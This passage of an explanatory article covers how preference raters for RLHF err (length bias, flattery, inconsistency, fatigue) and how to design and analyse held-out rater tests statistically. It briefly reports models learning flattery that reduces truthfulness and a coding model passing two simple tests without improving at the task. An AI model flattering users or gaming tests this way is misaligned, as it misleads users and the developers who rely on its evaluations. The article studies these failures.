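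If the bugs affected only the training, the evaluators' mistakes were still real. Under time pressure, they accepted more wrong answers from one model than from another and approved of it more. But the study can't show how often normal training produces such a model. The conditions also limit the study, because most people need well over three minutes to read a passage of that length. Even before RLHF, the evaluators were wrong about 42% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

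### Length and flattery

More recent work partly supports these findings, although it doesn't repeat the before-and-after comparison. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people trust confident answers too much in more than one language.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) tested how well people could recognise differences in quality that the researchers had deliberately introduced into outputs. People did this better and faster when they compared outputs directly than when they scored them against detailed criteria written by experts. But the better output was often longer, so the researchers rewrote the worse outputs to make them the longer ones and had annotators judge 300 of the new pairs. Under the study's assumptions, length accounted for about 66% of the original above-chance preference for the better outputs. Some of that effect may be reasonable,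 because a longer answer can contain more useful material, but a win rate doesn't show whether the extra length was useful or padding.

Flattery can also appeal to both groups of raters. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of the comparisons Anthropic collected to train its assistant. People were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs, and training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had also done well with users.

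### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed?

Some errors show up when the same person judges the same thing twice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes a PRISM participant who scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, when two requests to an AI system meant the same thing but used different words, the same person's harm ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases.

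The researchers argue that developers should check whether such answers express a real preference before training on them. They found that removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. An appendix gives different numbers, from a test in which they repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority verdict. Compared with drawing from everyone, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half.

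*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 150 prompts, so 17 changes would be 11.3%. The published figure may include the 11 changes from the opposite filter, which would bring the share to 18.7%. Seventeen changes among about 91 prompts would also give that figure, if the analysis left some prompts out. In either case, the share would probably be lower in ordinary data, because the dataset's designers chose mostly borderline prompts.

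Filtering also removed many of the more permissive people, since the more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. The demographic mix may have changed less, because personal traits barely predicted inconsistency. But the researchers don't report that mix before and after filtering, and with only about 50 people left, it could have shifted by chance.

The measure of inconsistency makes this more worrying. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a topic, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random selections of prompts. Someone who scores requests by severity, whatever the topic, would look inconsistent even if they would give identical ratings next week, while someone who condemns almost every request on certain topics would look consistent. The filter may therefore have favoured one way of judging harm, as well as removing careless answers.

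Even a perfect measure of consistency would miss shared errors. A rater who always trusts confident answers will make the same choice every time. The researchers similarly acknowledge that an annotator can apply a mistaken reading of the criteria with complete consistency.

### When working conditions affect judgement

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest another source of shared error. Raters' mood, attention and stress may change as they work, and this may affect their choices. For example, raters who have spent hours reading about abuse or suicide may start to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation.

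If a fraction $f$ of judgements come from people in such a state, and the state raises the probability of choosing one answer by $\delta$, the overall probability becomes

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

where $p_0$ is the probability without the effect. Moods that push some people towards an answer and others away from it average out, like the chance quirks described earlier. A lean that most affected people share does not, even if their moods are independent, as when each person gets tired at a different time but tiredness makes everyone prefer shorter answers.

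Shared conditions, such as a stressful week at one vendor, can also make raters' errors correlated. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that with a correlation of 0.1 within teams of 200, 1,000 raters provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. This correlation makes chance errors much larger in any one dataset but doesn't change the average bias in their formula.

In one of their examples, 20% of judgements shift by 15 percentage points, so an even split becomes 53:47. The fitted difference in reward is 0.12 points. The policy that best balances reward against drift multiplies the odds between two answers by $e^{0.12/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the penalty on drift. At the penalty of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used, the odds of the favoured answer increase about 11-fold. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, but a small shift in the labels can still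 have a large effect on the model.

The proposal is a hypothesis with a test plan, and it has no data on preference raters. The numbers in these examples are illustrative. Most of the supporting evidence concerns content moderators, who often work under severe strain, and it is unclear how often preference raters work in similar conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that choices will drift as raters see more distressing material. Stable choices over a working session, after allowing for changes in topic and instructions, would count against the idea. Only developers and vendors hold the records needed to test the link with exposure directly.

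New raters could detect this kind of bias if they worked under better conditions than the labellers, but probably not if they worked the same shifts and read the same material.

### When preference is the aim

It may seem odd to call a preference an error. If people enjoy one poem more than another, no hidden fact about quality can prove them wrong. On this view, a preference gain is real if representative raters share it.

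This is right for tasks where the reader can experience everything that matters while reading. Examples include light verse, the wording of a birthday message, the tone of a casual chat and the layout of a list. Someone who likes long answers for their own sake isn't mistaken. The raters still need to resemble the users, since one user may like a detailed answer that another finds too long, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. The raters' choices also need to be stable enough to be informative.

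New raters' preferences are an unreliable measure of quality for medical advice, legal research, summaries of documents and computer code, because the user wants something that reading the answer alone can't confirm. A person who chose a program because it looked tidy would usually change their mind on learning that it deletes files. Many requests involve both taste and fact. A good travel plan, for example, depends on whether the user likes museums and whether the museums are open on the day of the visit.

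Emotional support is harder to classify because people may reasonably value comfort in itself. But *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* warns that a health assistant could learn to say what patients find comforting at the time instead of what helps them later. If a patient also wants to recover, their rating of the conversation measures only part of what they want.

### Checks that don't rest on preference

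A program can test a verifiable answer without asking anyone which output they prefer. This works for many maths and coding tasks, but only for what the tests cover. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the model learned to pass the two simple tests without improving at the whole task. The full set of tests revealed this because training hadn't rewarded the model for passing it. For factual writing, a checker can compare individual claims with sources, but this doesn't detect important omissions.

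Experts can judge work that no program can check if they have enough time. Three to five people with no time limit had established the correct answers to the questions about passages. The programmers had relevant experience, but they had only ten minutes per program and accepted many faulty ones. Experts can also share mistaken beliefs, so it helps if they record the evidence for each verdict.

How raters have to report errors also affects how many they miss. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people reviewing an AI system's suggestions missed more errors when they had to correct each one they reported, perhaps because this made reporting more work. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference.

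Raters without much expertise can do better if they can see the correct answer. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators with science or engineering degrees saw the reference answer beside two unlabelled responses. They judged correctness first and considered length, fluency and politeness only to break ties. They could also say that both responses were bad. This makes a confident tone less likely to sway them, but it requires a reliable reference answer.

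Later outcomes can reveal errors that nobody could have noticed when reading. A developer could randomly assign students to two versions of a tutor, then test what they can do without it a month later. For a coding assistant, it could count how many accepted changes programmers later had to undo. Random assignment matters because these results are slow and depend on much besides the model. Continued use is a poor substitute for these measures, because people might also return to a model that flatters them.

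## How should a test with held-out raters be designed and analysed?

To measure how much its labellers overstate a gain, a developer should have labellers and held-out raters judge the same pairs of outputs under the same instructions, which statisticians call a crossed design. Neither group should know which model wrote which output, and the order of the outputs in each pair should be random. The overstatement is the difference between the two groups' win rates, such as the 6 points between labellers and indifferent outsiders in the earlier example with bulleted lists.

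OpenAI's test of InstructGPT came close to this design but lacked the group sizes and percentages needed to measure the difference. A developer also has to get its labellers back, which is possible even after a long gap. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a Llama model on the PRISM preferences and had 530 of the original participants compare the models two years after supplying those preferences. Choosing among first answers from four models, participants picked the version trained on everyone's pooled preferences 28.5% of the time and the original Llama 22.0%. Of the choices that went to either of those two models, about 56% went to the trained version.

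All 530 participants had supplied training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether outsiders would share their preference. A matching group of new people could have shown this. Participants earned £12 an hour and took 52 minutes on average, so paying another 530 would have cost about £5,500. The new group would have had to judge at the same time as the returning participants, because people's experience with chatbots changes. The share of returning participants who used chatbots daily rose from 5% in 2023 to 32% in 2025.

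### Separating people from instructions

Judges who are given different instructions may disagree because of the instructions. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), eight human annotators often disagreed with an AI judge, but the annotators had brief instructions and the judge had a detailed scoring guide with examples. Their disagreement may therefore be weak evidence of a difference between the judges themselves.

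The remedy is to give a random half of each group the training instructions and the other half new ones. Here is an invented result:

| Raters | Training instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers | 75% | 71% |
| Held-out raters | 69% | 68% |

A developer with only the top-left and bottom-right figures would see a fall of 7 points but couldn't explain it. The full table shows that the groups differ by 6 points under the training instructions but only 3 under the new ones, perhaps because the researchers had coached the labellers to apply the old instructions strictly. Since the effect of changing the people depends on the instructions, the developer should report all four win rates. Each person should see only one set of instructions during the test, although labellers given the new set may keep old habits.

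The developer can then have a sample of the target population judge the same outputs under the new instructions. If these users give the trained model 67%, the held-out raters, who gave it 68%, were a good substitute, and later tests of similar changes could rely on hired raters. If the users give it 58%, hired raters can't replace them. Suitable people may be hard to find. *PLURAL* (2026), a dataset for training models on values from different countries, includes a test with participants from India, Brazil and Japan, but Prolific had too few people in Malaysia and Zimbabwe.

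### Why one rater's judgements aren't independent

The usual margin of error for a win rate assumes that every judgement is independent. But a rater who likes long answers will repeatedly favour the wordier model, so their hundredth judgement adds less information than a new rater's first.

The within-rater correlation, $\rho$, measures this. It is the share of the total variance in judgements that comes from differences between raters:

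$$\rho = \frac{\text{variance between raters}}{\text{variance between raters} + \text{variance within raters}}$$

If $\rho$ is 0, raters don't differ in how often they favour the trained model. If it is 1, each rater always chooses the same model. When every rater makes $m$ judgements, clustering multiplies the variance of the win rate by

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

The margin of error is multiplied by the square root of this number. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits the formula to Kish, who published it in 1965 for surveys that sample people in clusters.

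Suppose 20 raters make 100 judgements each and the trained model wins 70% of them. For 2,000 independent judgements, the 95% margin would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{2000}} = 2.0 \text{ points}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95. The margin becomes 2.0 × √5.95, or ±4.9 points, and the 2,000 judgements contain as much information as 336 independent ones. The difference between two such pools has a margin √2 times as large, ±6.9 points. If 200 raters make 10 judgements each instead, the multiplier falls to 1.45, and the margin on the difference is ±3.4 points.

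A value of 0.05 is near the low end of the estimates that can be drawn from *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026). Seven readers each judged 60 pairs of AI-written short stories, 20 for each of three contests between a model trained to reason step by step and one without that training. For overall preference, the variance between readers in the three contests was 0.22, 0.49 and 0.58 on the log-odds scale, or about 6%, 13% and 15% of the total. The multiplier uses the correlation between the choices themselves, which is slightly lower, at about 0.04, 0.10 and 0.11.

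An estimate from seven readers is imprecise, and people may differ more over fiction than over travel advice. Still, 0.05 is near the bottom of this range, so the table repeats the example with 0.10.

| Margin of error | Independent judgements | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pool, 20 raters × 100 judgements | ±2.0 | ±4.9 | ±6.6 |
| One pool, 200 raters × 10 judgements | ±2.0 | ±2.4 | ±2.8 |
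| Difference between two pools of 20 | ±2.8 | ±6.9 | ±9.4 |
| Difference between two pools of 200 | ±2.8 | ±3.4 | ±3.9 |

The story study also shows how clustering can change a conclusion. In one contest, GPT-5 won 62.9% of 140 choices against GPT-4o. If the choices were independent, the margin of error would be about ±8 points and GPT-5 would be clearly ahead. The interval that allows for differences between readers and between story pairs runs from 45.7% to 80.8%, so the typical reader might prefer either model. Across all three contests, one reader chose the reasoning model 37% of the time and another chose it 80%.

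### How many raters, and how many judgements each?

Collecting more judgements from the same people soon stops helping. Even with unlimited judgements from each of the 20 raters, the margin at $\rho$ = 0.05 would only fall from ±4.9 to ±4.5, because the sample would still reflect only 20 people's tastes.

New raters cost more than extra judgements, since each has to read the guide and practise. If adding a rater costs $c_r$ and each judgement costs $c_j$, the most precise result for a given budget comes from

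$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c_r}{c_j} \cdot \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

judgements per rater. Suppose preparation takes an hour, a judgement takes five minutes and $\rho$ is 0.05. The formula then gives about 15 judgements each. For the price of 20 raters making 100 judgements, the developer could have 83 raters making 15. That is 1,245 judgements instead of 2,000, but the margin narrows from ±4.9 points to ±3.3.

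A small gap between the groups doesn't show that they agree. With a margin of ±6.9, an observed gap of 2 points is consistent with labellers overstating the gain by as much as 9 points or understating it by as much as 5. A developer who wants to claim that the overstatement is below 5 points should set that limit in advance and check that the whole interval lies below it. With a margin of ±3.4, the observed gap would have to be under 1.6 points.

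Testing whether the instructions change the gap takes even more raters, because it compares two differences. With 200 raters in each cell of the earlier table, 800 in all, the margin of error on that comparison would be ±4.8 points, so the fall in the gap from 6 points to 3 could easily be chance.

### Random effects for raters and prompts

The multiplier assumes that everyone makes the same number of judgements, and it ignores differences between prompts. A mixed-effects model can handle both. For rater $i$ and prompt $j$, it sets the log-odds of choosing the trained model to

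$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \mu + \gamma h_i + u_i + w_j$$

Here $h_i$ is 1 for a held-out rater and 0 for a labeller, so $\gamma$ is the gap between the groups. The term $u_i$ is rater $i$'s own leaning, and $w_j$ is how much prompt $j$ favours the trained model. Both are random effects, so the analysis treats the raters and prompts as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies. *Who and What?* (2026) recommends including random effects even when raters turn out to have similar starting points.

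Treating raters as fixed limits the conclusion to the people in the study. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) re-examined their own benchmark in *Two Emojis of Difference*. Three Bangla speakers had rated how well emojis from eight models captured the emotion of 290 sentences, giving 6,960 judgements. The differences between models were highly significant when raters were treated as fixed (p < 10⁻¹⁶), but there was no evidence of any difference when they were treated as random (p = 0.76). Dropping one rater changed which model came first in two of the three cases.

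Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that a reliable ranking would need 27 raters, and that three could never provide one, however many sentences they rated. The estimate of 27 is rough because it depends on how much three people happened to differ.

If the whole pool of labellers takes part and the developer only wants to know how much this pool overstates this model's gain, differences between labellers add no sampling error, because they aren't a sample from a larger group. Only the held-out raters then need random effects. With 2,000 judgements from the full pool and 200 held-out raters making 10 each, this reduces the margin of error on the gap from ±3.4 points to ±3.1. To predict the result for another pool hired in the same way, the developer should treat the labellers as random too.

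Prompts matter less when nobody reuses them. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that allowing for repeated prompts hardly changed the margins in Arena data, where visitors mostly write their own prompts, though it didn't test for repeated voters. A crossed design, however, reuses every prompt. An easy prompt that raises both groups' win rates has little effect on the gap between them, but a prompt that the groups judge differently does affect it, so the statistical model should also let the gap vary between prompts.

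When a test compares more than two models, the analysis needs a separate effect for each rater's leaning toward each model. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) used such effects for listeners comparing synthetic voices, and included another for each listener's tendency to pick the first or second clip.

A mixed model's estimates describe a typical rater rather than the group average. If the raters' leanings have a variance of 0.49, a 70% win rate for the typical rater corresponds to about 68% for the whole group. The 68% is the figure to compare with an ordinary win rate.

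There is also a simpler method, clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for test questions that come in related groups. Applied to raters, it adds a term for every pair of judgements by the same person:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq k}(y_{ij} - \bar{y})(y_{ik} - \bar{y})}$$

Here $SE$ is the ordinary standard error, $N$ is the number of judgements, $y_{ij}$ is 1 if rater $i$ chose the trained model for prompt $j$, and $\bar{y}$ is the overall win rate. If raters lean consistently towards one model, the extra term is positive and the margin of error widens. The method works best with many raters because it tends to understate the error when there are only a few.

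### Weighting raters to match a population

Held-out raters may not match the target population even if the developer recruits them carefully. Suppose half of a product's users are under 45, but 160 of the 200 raters are. The trained model wins 75% of comparisons among the younger raters and 60% among the older ones. The unweighted win rate is 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 60%, or 72%. Weighting each age group by its share of users gives 0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 60%, or 67.5%.

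Each older rater now counts four times as much as each younger one, which makes the result less precise. The 200 weighted raters provide about as much information as 128 equally weighted ones, by the earlier formula for the effective number of labellers. Recruiting 100 people from each age group would avoid this loss of precision.

The right weights depend on the claim. Census weights, which Petrova and colleagues used for HUMAINE's overall ranking, suit a claim about the public, but a claim about a product needs weights that match its users. Weighting can't make up for a group with no raters, and it corrects only for traits that the developer recorded. Older people who do paid studies online may be more comfortable with technology than others their age, so giving their ratings more weight may still misrepresent older people as a whole.

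### Correcting for how people use a scale

When raters give scores rather than choose between outputs, generous and harsh scorers can also distort the result. Raj's PEBS method, short for "per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage", corrects for this. It predicts the score that person $i$ gives an output from the reward model's score $r$:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_i r + \beta_i + \text{error}$$

The offset $\beta_i$ shows how generous the person is, and the slope $\alpha_i$ shows how widely they spread their scores. Estimates from a few ratings are unreliable, so PEBS moves each one towards the average for all raters. The weight on a person's own offset is

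$$\omega_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n_i}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of offsets between people, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the error and $n_i$ is the person's number of ratings. With the values that Raj estimated for PRISM ($\tau^2$ = 115.7 and $\sigma$ = 23.5), somebody with 6 ratings keeps 56% of their own offset and somebody with 60 keeps 93%.

On PRISM, the typical error in predicting a score fell from 25.5 points out of 100 to 23.3, the 8.6% reduction mentioned earlier. In a stricter test, on conversations that PEBS had not used, the reduction was 5.9%. Most of the benefit came from correcting the offsets. Predictions still got worse for 28% of people.

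In a held-out test, PEBS could help if different people score the two models, since the trained model might happen to get the more generous scorers. If everyone scores both models, subtracting each person's score for one model from their score for the other already removes the offset due to that person's generosity.

PEBS can't correct for an unrepresentative pool of raters. It doesn't change anyone's choices, so a pool that prefers bulleted lists will still prefer them after the correction. It also has no scores from people who never took part. It moves the estimates for people who contributed only a few ratings towards the pool's average. Raj recommends checking the effect on minority raters when their unusual scores matter to a decision.

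### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge a held-out result only if they know how the developer produced it. The most useful details are these:

| Topic | What to report |
|---|---|
| Recruitment | Vendors or channels, countries, pay and dates, for labellers and raters |
| Screening | Tests and pass marks, reasons for exclusion, and the result with excluded raters put back |
| Overlap with training | How many raters supplied preferences or example answers, or helped to choose the checkpoint |
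| Instructions | The full guides for training and evaluation, and any coaching |
| Numbers | Raters in each group, judgements per rater and the estimated within-rater correlation |
| Results | Win rate, ties and margin of error for each group, as numbers |

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports much of this for its 46 outside contractors. Each had at least a bachelor's degree in the subject of the documents they graded, and earned $35 an hour. The researchers wrote the guidelines, but a separate team recruited the contractors and handled all contact with them. That team could exclude people only for reasons unrelated to the two measures under comparison, such as failing attention checks or rarely agreeing with others. It excluded one person. The paper's comparison of the main result with and without that person's 14 reviews is especially useful, because it shows that the exclusion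 made almost no difference (72.3% with them, 72.4% without).

An overall result can hide differences between groups. In *PLURAL*'s test, participants preferred the new model to the original 66% of the time overall, but 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil. The Brazilian result wasn't clearly different from 50%, so the overall figure alone would have made the preference seem more consistent across countries than it was in the test.

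Cost is a weak reason to skip such a test before a major release. At HUMAINE's rates of £9 an hour and about 15 minutes per comparison, 2,000 comparisons would cost £4,500 in pay. Specialists at $35 an hour would cost $17,500 for the same time. Meta collected far more comparisons, 1.4 million, to train Llama 2-Chat. The full design, with two sets of instructions and a user sample, costs several times more and would be excessive for every checkpoint. A developer could run it once or twice a year and use a smaller panel in between.

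Confidentiality is a better objection. A developer may not want outsiders to see an unreleased model, but held-out raters can sign the same confidentiality agreements as labellers, and the developer can publish the results after release. If a contract prevents the developer from naming its vendor, it can still say that both groups came through the same one. Privacy justifies withholding some details about the raters, since a breakdown showing one rater from a small country could identify that person. Combining small groups would protect them without hiding the overall numbers.

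Trained raters know the guide and may notice errors that newcomers miss, so held-out raters who like a model less may have overlooked an improvement. To test this, developers could give a random half of the held-out raters the same training as the labellers. If the gap to the labellers closes only in that half, the training explains it. The training may have taught those raters to notice errors or to share the labellers' tastes, and checking a sample of the disputed answers for errors would help to show which. The users should stay untrained, because the people who will use the product won't have read the guide.
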